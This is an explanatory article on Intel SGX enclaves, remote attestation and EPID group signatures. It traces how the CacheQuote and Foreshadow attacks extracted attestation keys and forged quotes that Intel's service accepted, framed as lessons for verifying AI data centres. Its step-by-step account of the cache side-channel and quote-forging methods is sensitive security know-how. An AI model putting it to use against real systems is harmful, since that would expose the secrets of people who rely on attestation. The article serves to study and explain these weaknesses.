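# Intel SGX's withdrawal from PCs and its stolen attestation keys: lessons for AI verification

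## What SGX was built to do and how an enclave proves its identity

Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a set of processor instructions that lets a program run in a protected region of memory, called an enclave, and prove to a remote party what code is running there. It is a type of trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates a program's code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Intel introduced SGX on PC processors in 2015. Researchers then repeatedly extracted the secret keys that the proof depends on, Intel dropped SGX from its newer PC processors, and in April 2025 it closed the web service that checked proofs from PCs. Intel's server processors still support SGX, and in 2025 researchers extracted keys from them too, using cheap equipment attached to the memory. This history matters for artificial intelligence because the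 same kind of proof, made by servers and graphics processors, could let a company or a state show others what its data centres are running.

SGX addresses a problem that arises when someone's data or software is on a machine that someone else controls. A hospital that rents a server, or a film studio that sends a film to a stranger's PC, wants to know that the machine runs the agreed software and that nobody is reading the data. It can't rely on the machine's own report, because the machine's owner can make it send any answer. Costan and Devadas, in *Intel SGX Explained*, an analysis from MIT, call this the problem of secure remote computation and regard it as unsolved in the general case. Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, handled only a limited family of computations, and they judged it too slow to be practical. Trusted hardware is a compromise in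 which the user no longer has to trust the machine's owner but must trust the manufacturer of a chip inside it.

### From the whole machine to one program

Before SGX, the most common hardware of this kind was the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small tamper-resistant chip, separate from the processor, that holds a signing key and some registers, which reset when the computer restarts. As the computer boots, each piece of software computes a cryptographic hash of the next piece (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes) and sends it to the TPM. The TPM hashes the old register value *R* together with the new hash *h* and stores the result, *R′* = *H*(*R*, *h*). The register therefore depends on everything loaded so far, and software cannot remove its own hash from the record. A remote party asks for a signed copy of the register and compares it with the value it expects.

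In practice the record covered too much. It included the operating system and every device driver, and because computers have different devices and update constantly, nobody could maintain a list of acceptable values. It also depended on the first hash being correct, but most computers kept their startup firmware in a rewritable memory chip, so an attacker who rewrote the firmware could falsify everything after it. Intel's Trusted Execution Technology, the direct predecessor of SGX, narrowed the record to one virtual machine, which still contained a whole operating system. SGX narrowed it to a single small program and treated all other software on the machine as potentially hostile. Costan and Devadas use the example of a service that processes medical images. The code that decrypts, processes and re-encrypts the images goes into the enclave, and the code that receives and stores the uploaded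 files stays outside.

### Enclaves, identities and sealed data

*Innovative Instructions and Software Model for Isolated Execution*, by Intel engineers McKeen, Alexandrovich and colleagues, defines an enclave as a protected area within an application's address space. The operating system still allocates the enclave's memory and decides when the enclave runs, but the processor checks every access to that memory. The processor returns a dummy value when outside software tries to read the memory, and ignores attempts to write to it. This holds even for the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides one computer among several operating systems).

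The untrusted operating system also loads the enclave, so the processor has to measure what is loaded. As the operating system copies in the program in 4-kilobyte pages, the processor logs the pages' contents, positions and access permissions. A final instruction closes the log and allows the enclave to start. The SHA-256 hash of this log is the enclave's measurement, which Intel calls MRENCLAVE. Changing one measured byte or moving one page changes the hash, so a malicious operating system that loads the wrong program cannot give it the right measurement.

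An enclave starts without secrets because anyone can inspect its code and data before they are loaded. A password or decryption key has to arrive after loading, from somebody who has first checked what the enclave is.

Each enclave has a second identity, MRSIGNER, which identifies its developer. The developer signs a certificate containing the expected measurement. The processor checks the signature, compares the expected measurement with the one it computed, and stores a hash of the developer's public key as MRSIGNER. All enclaves from one developer therefore share the same MRSIGNER, even though each build has its own MRENCLAVE.

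The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of parts that must all be sound for the protection to hold. According to *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013), SGX's TCB consists of the processor's hardware and firmware and the software inside the enclave. That list is far shorter than the TPM's, although it should also include a few enclaves that Intel supplies.

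The contents of an enclave's memory are lost when it closes, so it must seal any data it needs to keep. It gets a sealing key from the processor, encrypts the data and passes the result to the operating system to store on disk. The processor derives the key from a secret of its own and from the enclave's identity, which the developer can set to be either MRENCLAVE or MRSIGNER. A key based on MRENCLAVE is available only to the same build on the same processor, so an updated enclave can't open the old data. A key based on MRSIGNER lets other enclaves from the same developer open it. A security version number prevents an older, vulnerable version from opening data that a newer one has sealed under its own number.

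### Two root keys and three Intel enclaves

SGX relies on two secret random numbers, the Root Seal Key and the Root Provisioning Key, which Intel burns into each processor during manufacture. The processor derives sealing keys from the Root Seal Key, and Intel says it keeps no record of that key. Intel does keep a copy of the Root Provisioning Key, because it needs a shared secret to recognise a genuine processor over the network.

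Outsiders have to take Intel's word about the Root Seal Key. *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient* (Swami, 2017) pointed out that Intel had not made clear whether the processor generates this key internally or whether factory equipment generates it, injects it and then destroys the outside copy. Swami argued that unless the key originates inside the chip, one should assume that Intel knows it. His argument rests on missing documentation, and he offered no evidence that Intel had kept any such key. But a verifier who regards Intel, or a government with power over Intel, as a possible adversary cannot tell from a quote whether Intel has the key.

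Some of SGX's own functions were too complicated to build into the processor, and Intel wrote them as enclaves. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*, list three of these architectural enclaves:

- The Launch Enclave controls which other enclaves may start. Costan and Devadas objected strongly to it, since it obliged a computer's owner to obtain Intel's approval for software on the owner's own machine.
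- The Provisioning Enclave obtains the attestation key, the private key with which the machine will sign statements about its enclaves.
- The Quoting Enclave uses the attestation key to sign those statements.

*SGAxe*, by van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin, describes how the Provisioning Enclave passes the attestation key to the Quoting Enclave. The Provisioning Enclave contacts an Intel server, uses the Root Provisioning Key to show that it runs on a genuine processor, and obtains a private attestation key. In the original design, this is a member's key in a group signature scheme, which hides which processor signed. The Provisioning Enclave seals the key under Intel's developer identity and gives the encrypted file to the operating system. The Quoting Enclave is also signed by Intel, so it can derive the same sealing key and open the file. The operating system, which SGX assumes to be hostile,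 therefore holds an encrypted copy of the attestation key that anyone who learns the sealing key can decrypt.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose that a film player on a PC needs the key that decrypts a disc. The studio's server will release the key only to an approved version of the player, one that does not copy films. The player's decryption code runs in an enclave, and its menus and buttons run outside as ordinary software. Remote attestation, the process by which the enclave satisfies the server, follows the sequence that Anati and colleagues set out:

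1. The player contacts the server, which replies with a challenge containing a fresh random number. The number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.
2. The ordinary part of the player passes the challenge to the enclave, together with the identity of the Quoting Enclave.
3. The enclave generates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. It puts the public key and its response to the challenge into a short message, hashes the message, and asks the processor for a report. The report contains MRENCLAVE, MRSIGNER, the enclave's settings, the security version of the hardware and the hash of the message. The processor adds an authentication code, computed with a key that only it and the Quoting Enclave can obtain.
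4. The player forwards the report to the Quoting Enclave.
5. The Quoting Enclave recomputes the authentication code. A match means that the report came from a real enclave on the same processor. The Quoting Enclave then replaces the code with a signature made with the attestation key, and the signed result is the quote.
6. The player sends the quote and the enclave's message to the server.
7. The server checks the signature, in the original system usually through a service that Intel ran. It compares MRENCLAVE with the approved value, confirms that the hash in the quote matches the message, and looks for its own random number. If everything agrees, it encrypts the disc key with the enclave's public key and sends it. Only the enclave has the private key needed to decrypt it, and it can seal the disc key for next time.

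The local report has to be converted into a quote because its authentication code uses a shared key. Anyone who can check such a code can also forge one, so Intel could not give the key to every film studio. A quote carries a signature instead, which a verifier can check using only public information.

All the messages pass through software that SGX's designers assumed to be hostile. This software can block the messages, but it cannot alter them undetected without one of the keys. The server must also check the enclave's settings, which include a debug flag. An enclave with this flag set is measured as normal but has no real protection, because debugging instructions can read and change most of its memory.

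Binding the enclave's public key to the quote in step 3 is easy to overlook. Swami describes a key-management service whose client verified an enclave's quote and then sent commands that nothing tied to that enclave. A dishonest cloud provider could have used a real enclave to answer the attestation request, then carried out every later command in ordinary software, where it could read the keys. A measurement also describes the enclave only at the moment it starts. If the approved film player contains a bug that leaks the disc key, the quote will still be valid.

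Intel had working examples of SGX software before SGX reached the market. *Using Innovative Instructions to Create Trustworthy Software Solutions*, by Hoekstra, Lal and colleagues, describes a viewer for confidential documents that they built on prototype hardware, with a server that released each document's key to an authenticated enclave. They tried to steal keys, alter usage policies and impersonate the application, and they report that the viewer withstood these attacks and passed two rounds of outside penetration testing. These are Intel's own results, and the paper lists only attacks on the application, with no attempt to extract the attestation key.

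### Why everything depends on the attestation key

A server can examine a remote processor only through the messages it receives. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can imitate any other computing hardware in software. Swami concludes that the real processor must hold a secret that the imitation lacks, because otherwise no exchange of messages could tell them apart.

In SGX's attestation, that secret is the attestation key. A forger who has obtained one can get the disc key from the example above without using an enclave. He writes a quote that contains the approved player's MRENCLAVE, which is not secret, along with the server's random number and a public key of his own, and signs it with the attestation key. The quote passes all the server's checks, so the server encrypts the disc key for a program running in ordinary memory, where the forger can read it.

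The damage extends to results as well as secrets. If a customer accepts a calculation because an attested enclave performed it, a forger can supply any answer with a valid attestation signature. Van Schaik and colleagues describe the attestation key as the only thing that differentiates a secure enclave on Intel hardware from a malicious simulator. Even if the access checks and encrypted memory work perfectly on every honest machine, they don't protect a verifier who is talking to a dishonest one.

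### What SGX was meant to withstand

Intel designed SGX on the assumption that an attacker could control everything outside the processor package, including the memory chips and the wires connecting them to the processor (the memory bus). In Intel's early papers, McKeen and colleagues state that the processor automatically encrypts enclave data and protects its integrity whenever the data leaves the package for main memory, which prevents an attacker with a memory probe from viewing, modifying or replaying it. Hoekstra and colleagues say that this protection holds even if someone who wants the data has physical control of the machine. Van Bulck and colleagues still listed memory-bus probes among the attacks an enclave could resist.

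SGX encrypted the contents of memory but left the addresses visible, so a probe on the bus could in principle reveal which locations an enclave was using. Costan and Devadas knew of no successful attack of this kind, but they also found no formal specification of the encryption hardware against which to test the claimed protection. Intel did not claim to protect against attacks on the processor chip itself or attacks that measure its power consumption. Costan and Devadas thought the exclusion of power analysis was understandable, since defences against it are expensive and have to be built into the lowest levels of the hardware.

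They were much less forgiving about side channels in software. A side-channel attack infers a secret from the side effects of a computation, such as its timing or its use of the processor's caches (small, fast memories that programs share). SGX's documentation grouped cache-timing attacks with complex physical attacks, yet a program without special privileges can carry out a cache-timing attack. SGX also assumes that the operating system may be hostile, which makes the attacker stronger because the operating system schedules the enclave and manages its memory. It can mark all of the enclave's pages as absent, so that each time the enclave touches a page, the processor reports a fault to the operating system and identifies the page. The attacker gradually collects a trace of the enclave's activity from these faults.

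Intel wrote in its documentation, quoted by van Schaik and colleagues, that "preventing side channel attacks is a matter for the enclave developer". It advised developers to write programs whose memory access pattern does not depend on secret data. Costan and Devadas accepted that this may be possible for simple code but knew of no method that would extend it to large programs. They concluded that a security-conscious developer could not in good conscience rely on SGX for secure remote computation.

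Intel's own programmers also had to guard against cache attacks. A TPM keeps its attestation key in a separate tamper-resistant chip. SGX uses much of the same vocabulary, but it keeps the key in the Quoting Enclave, software that runs on the main processor and shares caches with other programs. Costan and Devadas warned that a cache attack on the Quoting Enclave would yield the processor's attestation key and "completely compromise SGX".

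## EPID group keys and Intel's attestation service

In the original SGX design, a processor had to prove it was genuine without revealing which processor it was. If every PC had its own certificate, each online service that received a quote could recognise the machine, and services could compare records to track its owner. Intel avoided this with Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a group signature scheme in which one public key verifies signatures made with many private keys. A valid signature shows only that some member of the group made it. Brickell and Li, then at Intel, set out the mathematics in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*.

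EPID has an issuer that admits members, platforms that sign, verifiers that check signatures, and a revocation manager that lists bad keys. In SGX, each processor is a platform, and Intel took all the other roles.

### How a processor joins a group

A processor joins through a protocol in which Intel certifies a secret number that it never sees. The Provisioning Enclave picks two random numbers, *f* and *r*, and computes

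*C = h₁^f · h₂^r*

where *h₁* and *h₂* are public. It sends *C* to Intel with a zero-knowledge proof that it knows *f* and *r*, meaning a proof that convinces Intel without revealing either number. Intel cannot work out *f* from *C*, because *r* masks it. Intel then picks random numbers *x* and *s* and uses its secret issuing key *γ* to compute

*A = (g₁ · C · h₂^s)^(1/(x + γ))*

where *g₁* is also public. Intel returns *A*, *x* and *s*. The enclave adds *r* and *s* to get *y*, and checks the result against the group's public key. The processor's private key is now (*A*, *x*, *y*, *f*), in which the first three numbers are Intel's certificate on *f*.

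Intel must also verify that the request comes from a real processor, so another Intel enclave signs it with a key derived from the Root Provisioning Key. Swami points out that the exchange includes a permanent identifier for the processor. Intel therefore knows which processor joined the group, and the privacy claim is only that it cannot recognise that processor's later signatures.

Swami doubted even that. During provisioning, the enclave sends Intel a backup of *f*, encrypted with a key derived from both of the processor's root keys. If Intel knows the Root Seal Key, as Swami thought users should assume, it can decrypt *f*. Users would then lose their anonymity, but Intel would gain little power to forge quotes, because it holds *γ* and could already admit a software imitation to the group.

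### Linkable and unlinkable quotes

To sign a quote, the Quoting Enclave takes a number *B*, called the base, and computes a pseudonym

*K = B^f*

It then proves in zero knowledge that it holds a valid certificate on the same *f* that produced *K*. The proof is tied to the contents of the quote, so nobody can attach it to a different quote. From *B*, *K* and the proof, the verifier learns that an unrevoked member of a particular group signed the quote. The quote also contains the group's number and the security versions of the processor and the Quoting Enclave.

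The choice of *B* determines whether a verifier can link two quotes to one machine. Intel offered two modes, and each service chose one when it registered. In random base mode, every signature has a new random *B*. In name base mode, *B* comes from a fixed name, so a processor produces the same *K* each time it signs under that name.

Small numbers make the difference visible. Suppose that all multiplication is modulo 23 (divide by 23 and keep the remainder) and that a machine's secret *f* is 7. It sends two quotes in each mode:

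| Mode | First quote (*B*, *K*) | Second quote (*B*, *K*) |
|---|---|---|
| Name base | (4, 8) | (4, 8) |
| Random base | (2, 13) | (3, 2) |

In name base mode the pairs match, so the verifier knows that one key made both quotes. Another machine with *f* = 5 would send (4, 12), which would not match. In random base mode, the verifier would have to decide whether the exponent that turns 2 into 13 also turns 3 into 2. With numbers this small, anyone can try every exponent. With the 256-bit numbers SGX uses, cryptographers believe this problem, called the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem, is infeasible to solve.

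The first 16 bytes of the 32-byte name behind *B* are always the identifier of the service requesting the quote. Swami claimed that SGX quotes were therefore never truly unlinkable, but the other 16 bytes can still vary. Intel can see from the fixed half which service a processor is dealing with, but that half does not by itself identify the processor.

Intel's portal recommended name base mode "to protect against compromise". Without it, a thief with one stolen key can sign any number of unlinkable quotes, each of which could have come from any processor in a group that van Schaik and colleagues put in the millions. In name base mode, all the thief's quotes to one service carry the same pseudonym, so the service can count or block them.

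### Three revocation lists

Before EPID, the main scheme for anonymous hardware signatures was Direct Anonymous Attestation, designed for the TPM. Its revocation manager could revoke a key only after finding the key itself, for instance because an attacker had posted it online. The scheme also had an option to revoke by signature, but this made every signature under the same name linkable. Brickell and Li wanted to revoke a key on the evidence of one bad signature and leave everyone else anonymous. SGX had three lists:

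- **Private keys (PrivRL).** This list contains the *f* values of keys that Intel has found. For each one, the verifier computes *B^f* and rejects the quote if the answer equals *K*. In the example above, a verifier who learns that *f* = 7 can compute 2⁷ = 13 and 3⁷ = 2 and recognise both random base quotes. The machine's past signatures therefore lose their anonymity too, which Brickell and Li intended as a penalty.
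- **Signatures (SigRL).** This list contains (*B*, *K*) pairs from signatures that Intel believes to be fraudulent. A processor must add a proof to each new quote that its own *f* did not produce any of them. If (2, 13) is on the list, the machine with *f* = 7 cannot give this proof, whatever new base it uses. The machine with *f* = 5 can, since 2⁵ = 9.
- **Groups (GroupRL).** Intel can revoke a whole group. It needs no knowledge of which key was stolen, but every honest processor in the group loses its ability to attest along with the thief.

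Brickell and Li give an example of how a signature could get onto the list. An attacker extracts an EPID key and uses it to obtain a content protection key from a film server. He builds the content key into a program for copying films but keeps the EPID key secret. Investigators who find the program can extract the content key, look up which EPID signature was used to obtain it, and revoke the EPID key by adding that signature to the list.

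This works only because the attacker published something that led back to a signature. If he quietly uses the key to read secrets that a server sends him, Intel has no *f* to put on the first list and no suspicious signature to put on the second. The forged quotes pass the same mathematical checks as genuine ones. Group revocation could still stop him, but Intel would first have to suspect that a key from the group had been stolen.

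Each SigRL entry also makes quotes longer and slower to check. Swami notes that if a thief signs many unlinkable quotes before being caught, the revocation manager cannot tell which of them share a key and has to list every suspect signature.

Most group signature schemes let a manager open a signature and identify the signer, which would have made revocation easier. Brickell and Li left this out because it would let the manager trace anyone at any time without their knowledge. They accepted inefficient revocation because they expected it to be rare. They argued that with secure storage and a trusted execution environment built in hardware, an attacker could extract a key only by physical attack. SGX kept the key in an enclave on a shared processor, and from 2018 researchers extracted such keys using software alone.

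### Where Intel's approval was needed

A developer who wanted to use SGX attestation commercially had to deal with Intel several times, first for launch control. A processor would start an enclave only if the Launch Enclave had issued that enclave a token. According to Swami, the Launch Enclave based its decision on the enclave's measurement, its developer's identity, the privileges it requested, and an Intel-signed list of approved enclaves. The same check reserved the provisioning keys for Intel's own enclaves. Launch control was a weak way to withdraw approval, though, because an enclave that already had a token could use it indefinitely, even after Intel changed the policy.

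The service that received quotes, known as the relying party, also had to register with the Intel Attestation Service (IAS). According to Intel's IAS specification, each registered service received an identifier to include in its quotes and a secret key for making requests. Anyone could use the development version of IAS, but the production version required Intel's approval and, according to the portal, a commercial licence.

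IAS then gave a verdict on every quote. The mathematics of EPID lets anyone with the group's public key check a signature, but Intel's Quoting Enclave encrypted each signature so that only Intel could read it. A relying party fetched the current SigRL from IAS, passed it to the machine, and sent the resulting quote to IAS. IAS returned a signed report with one of these statuses:

| Status | Meaning | What the relying party could do |
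|---|---|---|
| OK | The signature is valid and the platform is up to date | Accept, if the enclave is also the right one |
| SIGNATURE_INVALID | The signature fails the check | Reject |
| KEY_REVOKED, SIGNATURE_REVOKED or GROUP_REVOKED | The key, one of its signatures or its whole group is on a revocation list | Reject |
| SIGRL_VERSION_MISMATCH | The machine did not use the latest SigRL | Send the new list and ask again; reject if the machine keeps failing |
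| GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE | The signature is valid but the platform lacks a security update | Decide whether to trust it |
| CONFIGURATION_NEEDED | The signature is valid but the machine may have a risky setting | Decide whether to trust it, or ask for a change of setting |
| SW_HARDENING_NEEDED | The signature is valid but the processor has a flaw that enclave code may need to counter | Find out whether the enclave has adequate protection |
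| CONFIGURATION_AND_SW_HARDENING_NEEDED | Both of the previous conditions apply | Assess both |

IAS judged only the platform, so a quote from a malicious enclave on a healthy processor would also get OK.

The last four statuses left the hardest decisions to the relying party. According to Intel's technical guidance, risky settings included hyper-threading (running two threads on one processor core), integrated graphics and an unlocked voltage control. Processors affected by Load Value Injection, an attack that feeds false values into an enclave's computation, always received one of the two hardening statuses, even with every update installed. IAS could not check whether the enclave's code contained the necessary defences. A relying party had to either refuse all these processors by insisting on OK or relax the rule and assess the enclave for itself.

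### TCB recovery

Intel expected to find flaws in SGX and designed a process, TCB recovery, for restoring trust after a patch. Anati (2016), in *TEE*, a presentation from Intel, explains the part that takes place on the machine. Together with the change at IAS, the sequence is:

1. Intel fixes the flaw. It can update enclaves and microcode (the processor's internal firmware) on machines already in use. It cannot replace their circuits, although new microcode can work around many hardware flaws.
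2. Intel raises the security version number of the component it has fixed.
3. The updated processor derives new sealing and provisioning keys that depend on the new number. The derivation runs one way, so an updated processor can still compute the older sealing keys, but one running the old microcode cannot compute the new ones.
4. The Provisioning Enclave contacts Intel again, proves with the new provisioning key that the machine has the update, and registers a new EPID key.
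5. Intel changes the data that IAS uses to evaluate quotes. Machines without the update begin to receive GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE.

In 2017, for example, Intel announced that the development version of IAS would start returning this status on August 21 for machines that did not meet new requirements linked to a security advisory, INTEL-SA-00076. Owners could not always clear the status with an ordinary system update. An Intel support article describes a machine that had the latest microcode from the operating system but was still out of date, because the SGX fixes needed microcode that loads earlier, from the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer). Owners generally depended on the computer's manufacturer for BIOS updates.

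Intel also decided when the change of status took effect. It warns in its guidance that an immediate change could cut off a large percentage of a service's users, and describes grace periods that give them time to update. During a grace period, IAS could return OK for a machine with a known flaw. Version 5 of the IAS interface let a relying party request the new evaluation data early if it was willing to lose some users.

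TCB recovery does not revoke the old EPID keys. If someone stole a key before the update and Intel doesn't know about the theft, a quote forged with that key receives GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE, the same status as a genuine quote from a PC that hasn't been updated. A relying party that accepts this status to avoid turning customers away can't tell the two apart.

### CacheQuote

EPID is complex because it was designed to protect privacy, but in 2018 Dall, De Micheli and colleagues showed in *CacheQuote* that Intel's implementation could fail to do so. They recovered *f* from a Quoting Enclave by observing how the enclave used the processor's cache.

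Each EPID signature contains a number of the form

*s = n + c·f* (mod *p*)

where *n* is a random number that the enclave uses once and *p* is a public prime. Anyone who can read the signature knows *s* and *c*, so anyone who also learned *n* could solve for *f*. Intel's programmers had taken care to hide the value of *n* from cache attacks. But their code processed *n* in blocks of five bits and skipped any empty blocks at the start, so a smaller *n* took fewer rounds of a loop. The researchers interrupted the enclave every few instructions, checked which parts of the cache it had just used, and counted the rounds.

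A count of 49 meant that the first seven bits of *n* were zero, which happens in about one signature in 128. One such signature reveals little about *f*, but the researchers combined 37 of them using lattice reduction, a technique for finding a hidden number that satisfies many approximate equations. Collecting the 37 took about 10,600 signatures on a Dell laptop. They estimated that an attacker who inspected ambiguous measurements by hand would need fewer than 7,500.

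With *f*, an attacker can test whether *B^f = K* for any quote and so identify all of the machine's signatures, past and future. The attacker cannot forge quotes, because that also requires the certificate (*A*, *x*, *y*). To carry out the attack, the attacker must control the machine's operating system while taking the measurements and be able to read the encrypted signatures. For the experiment, Dall and colleagues replaced the encryption key in the Quoting Enclave with their own. In practice only an attestation provider could have read the signatures, and as far as they knew Intel was the only provider. They reported the flaw to Intel in January 2018, and it became CVE-2018-3691.

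The practical danger was therefore small, but Intel was also the party EPID was supposed to hide a machine's identity from. The attack also confirmed part of Costan and Devadas's warning about the Quoting Enclave, because cache measurements had revealed one component of the attestation key even though the programmers had tried to protect the code.

### Intel's reasons and its customers' objections

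Intel's *Introduction* to its later attestation system explains why the company had built IAS. While designing SGX, Intel's engineers noticed that hardly any services existed for general-purpose attestation with the TPM, so Intel provided a free one and used EPID to protect users' privacy. A central service also spared each relying party from maintaining revocation lists and tracking security updates. This was a reasonable arrangement for a film service with millions of customers on home PCs.

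Swami objected that the relying party could not check a signature itself and had to believe whatever Intel told it. If Intel lied about a signature, or a government compelled it to lie, an impostor could pose as a genuine enclave.

Intel eventually listed several objections in its documentation. Some customers ran networks that could not reach the internet, and others did not want to outsource decisions about trust. Peer-to-peer systems worked better without a single point of verification. Some environments also had requirements that conflicted with EPID's privacy. A data centre operator, for instance, may need to know which of its servers produced a quote, and EPID was designed to conceal that. Intel said in 2022 that it had dropped EPID from its newer Xeon Scalable server processors mainly because data centre customers had moved to a system that gave them more control and relied less on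 Intel's infrastructure.

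## Attestation keys extracted by software: Foreshadow and SGAxe, 2018 to 2020

Brickell and Li had expected that a thief would need a physical attack to extract an EPID key. In August 2018, researchers published Foreshadow, a software attack that could read the memory of any enclave on the affected processors. They used it to steal attestation keys from Intel's Quoting Enclave, then signed false quotes with them, which Intel's service approved. Intel patched the flaw and built fixes into its next processors. In 2020, a team that included two of the same researchers used an attack they named SGAxe to steal an attestation key from one of those newer processors, which had every update installed.

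### Why enclaves seemed immune to Meltdown

Foreshadow is a variation on Meltdown, an attack made public in January 2018. To save time, a modern processor starts executing instructions before determining whether they should run, and discards their results if they should not. When a program on a vulnerable Intel processor tried to read a byte of the operating system's memory, the processor raised an exception (an error signal that interrupts the program), but only after a short delay. During the delay, the instructions that followed could already use the byte. Researchers call these instructions transient because the processor later discards their results.

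Anything that a transient instruction had loaded into the cache stayed there after the processor discarded the instruction's results. An attacker could therefore write instructions that used the secret byte to choose which memory location to load. The attacker then timed a read of each possible location, and the fast one revealed the byte.

This failed against enclaves. Van Bulck and colleagues explain that when a program makes a forbidden read of enclave memory, the processor returns the dummy value 0xFF instead of raising an exception. Intel calls this abort page semantics. Transient instructions also receive 0xFF, so they have no secret to leave in the cache.

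Many people took this to mean that SGX had escaped the problem. The slides for the *Foreshadow* conference talk (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) give two examples. In February 2018 the *International Business Times* wrote that enclaves "remain protected and completely secure". In March, Anjuna, which sells software for running programs in enclaves, explained that the processor redirects such reads to an abort page, "which has no value".

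SGXPectre, a related attack, made an enclave leak its secrets through transient instructions, but it worked only if the enclave's code contained a suitable sequence of instructions. In theory, a developer could find and remove such sequences, which fitted Intel's position that side channels were the developer's problem. According to its researchers' website, Foreshadow worked even on an enclave with perfect code.

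### Foreshadow's three phases

The order of the processor's checks left a gap in this protection. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, and the processor looks up the matching physical address in page tables, which the operating system maintains. Each page table entry includes a flag that shows whether the page is present in memory. The processor substituted the dummy value only if this lookup succeeded. If the flag marked the page as not present, the processor abandoned the lookup and prepared an exception, and the enclave check never took effect.

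The processor still took the physical address from the failed entry and looked it up in the L1 data cache, the small, fast cache closest to the processor core. SGX encrypts enclave data in main memory but keeps it unencrypted in the caches so the enclave can work on it. If the requested byte was in L1, the transient instructions received its real value. Intel named the flaw L1 Terminal Fault.

The attacker reads one byte at a time, using an array with 256 slots, one for each value that a byte can have. The slots are 4 kilobytes apart, so that the processor doesn't load a neighbouring slot by anticipating the next read. Van Bulck and colleagues divide the attack into three phases:

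1. **Bring the enclave's data into L1.** The attacker can run the enclave until it uses the secret. An attacker who controls the operating system doesn't have to run it at all. Memory for enclaves is limited, so SGX has instructions that move an encrypted enclave page out to ordinary memory and back again. When the page returns, the processor decrypts it and leaves the whole page in L1.
2. **Read the secret transiently.** The attacker removes all access permissions from the page, which marks it as not present, and then tries to read the secret byte. The read is bound to fail, but the transient instructions first use the byte to load the slot with the same number. If the byte is 83, they load slot 83.
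3. **Recover the byte by timing.** The processor raises its exception and cancels the transient instructions. The attacker catches the exception and times a read of every slot. Slot 83 responds much faster than the others because it is in the cache.

The basic attack did not need administrator privileges, because an ordinary program can remove permissions from its own memory. SGX's designers meant it to resist a hostile operating system, but an unprivileged program on the same machine could read an enclave's secrets. An attacker who controlled the operating system could also interrupt an enclave at any chosen point and copy all its memory and register contents.

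Mark Silberstein, one of the researchers, wrote in the blog Computer Architecture Today that he thought Foreshadow probably exploited a plain bug, as Meltdown did, rather than a deliberate trade of security for speed. The processor used the address in a page-table entry but ignored the part that marked the entry as invalid. He also noted that the attack would have been impossible if the processor running the enclave had not shared its caches with other software. He saw this as a reason for putting security functions on a separate processor, as the TPM does.

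### From reading memory to forging a quote

Foreshadow let an attacker read an enclave but not change its code or data in memory. The researchers could still forge quotes, because the operating system already had the attestation key in encrypted form. They used Foreshadow to read the Quoting Enclave's sealing key, then used that key to decrypt the stored file containing the attestation key, the machine's private EPID key. They could then sign quotes for any measurement they chose.

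Van Bulck and colleagues say that experts with detailed knowledge of SGX wrote Intel's enclaves and that nobody had found an obvious security flaw in them. The code erased sensitive data as soon as possible, but an attacker who can pause an enclave at any point can copy a key before the code erases it.

The researchers sent their counterfeit quotes to IAS, which approved them even though the supposed enclave was ordinary software they controlled, running outside SGX. They also extracted the secret that the Launch Enclave uses to approve other enclaves. Van Bulck and colleagues report in their summary of the attack that they used this secret to start their own production enclaves, bypassing Intel's launch control.

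A forged quote exposes secrets that a server sends to an enclave, such as the film player's disc key. A stolen sealing key also endangers stored data. An enclave uses this key both to encrypt a file and to compute an authentication code that reveals any alteration. An attacker with the key can decrypt the file, change it, re-encrypt it and compute a valid new code. The enclave will accept the altered contents when it next opens the file.

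The victim was unlikely to notice the attack. According to *Foreshadow*, it leaves no traces in typical log files, and an attacker with full control of the machine could probably edit the logs anyway. Intel therefore had no list of stolen keys to revoke.

How much the episode counted against SGX's design was open to argument. The researchers wrote that they had exploited an implementation bug and had not undermined SGX's architecture or trusted execution environments in general. Anjuna quoted this passage on its blog as the silver lining. The passage describes the bug fairly but doesn't explain the extent of the damage, which resulted from Intel's decision to give the attestation key the same protection as every other enclave's secrets. Silberstein called the SGX hardware a single point of failure for the whole system, and the conference slides ended by advising designers to avoid single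 points of failure.

### Disclosure and Intel's response

Two teams found the flaw independently. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium notified Intel on January 3, 2018, and a group from the Technion, the University of Michigan, the University of Adelaide and Data61, an Australian research agency, did so on January 23. Intel investigated and found that the flaw also exposed data well beyond SGX. A malicious program could use it to read the operating system's memory, and a virtual machine in a cloud could use it to read other customers' data on the same server. According to AppleInsider's *'Foreshadow' Intel processor attack bypasses protections for secure data held on chip*, Intel began distributing fixes in May. It published its advisory, *Q3 2018 Speculative Execution Side Channel Update* (2018), on August 14, the day the attack became public.

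Intel rated the SGX variant High, with a score of 7.3, and the other two Medium, at 6.5. The SGX variant affected all Skylake and Kaby Lake Core processors with SGX, but not Atom processors with SGX.

Operating system updates could limit the wider problem by keeping useful addresses out of the entries for absent pages. These updates didn't protect SGX, because a hostile operating system would leave the addresses in place. Enclaves needed new microcode, which emptied the L1 cache whenever the processor left an enclave. Owners also had to turn off hyper-threading, because two threads on the same core share L1, and an attacker on one thread could read an enclave's data while the enclave was running on the other.

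A stolen key could still do harm. Intel carried out a TCB recovery, and CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, advised users to consider replacing the keys of both the platform and their SGX applications in case they had already been stolen. Machines without the updates remained exposed, and researchers later used Foreshadow against PowerDVD, a commercial disc player.

Silberstein was unhappy with how Intel had handled the disclosure. He said the embargo lasted eight months, during which Intel presumably warned a few large companies but told the researchers nothing. He found Intel's public explanation too simplified to show what had gone wrong, and asked whether anyone could be sure that fixes aimed at the symptoms would be enough. He suggested that an independent body, like the World Health Organization, manage such disclosures.

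### Other attacks and the problem with clearing buffers

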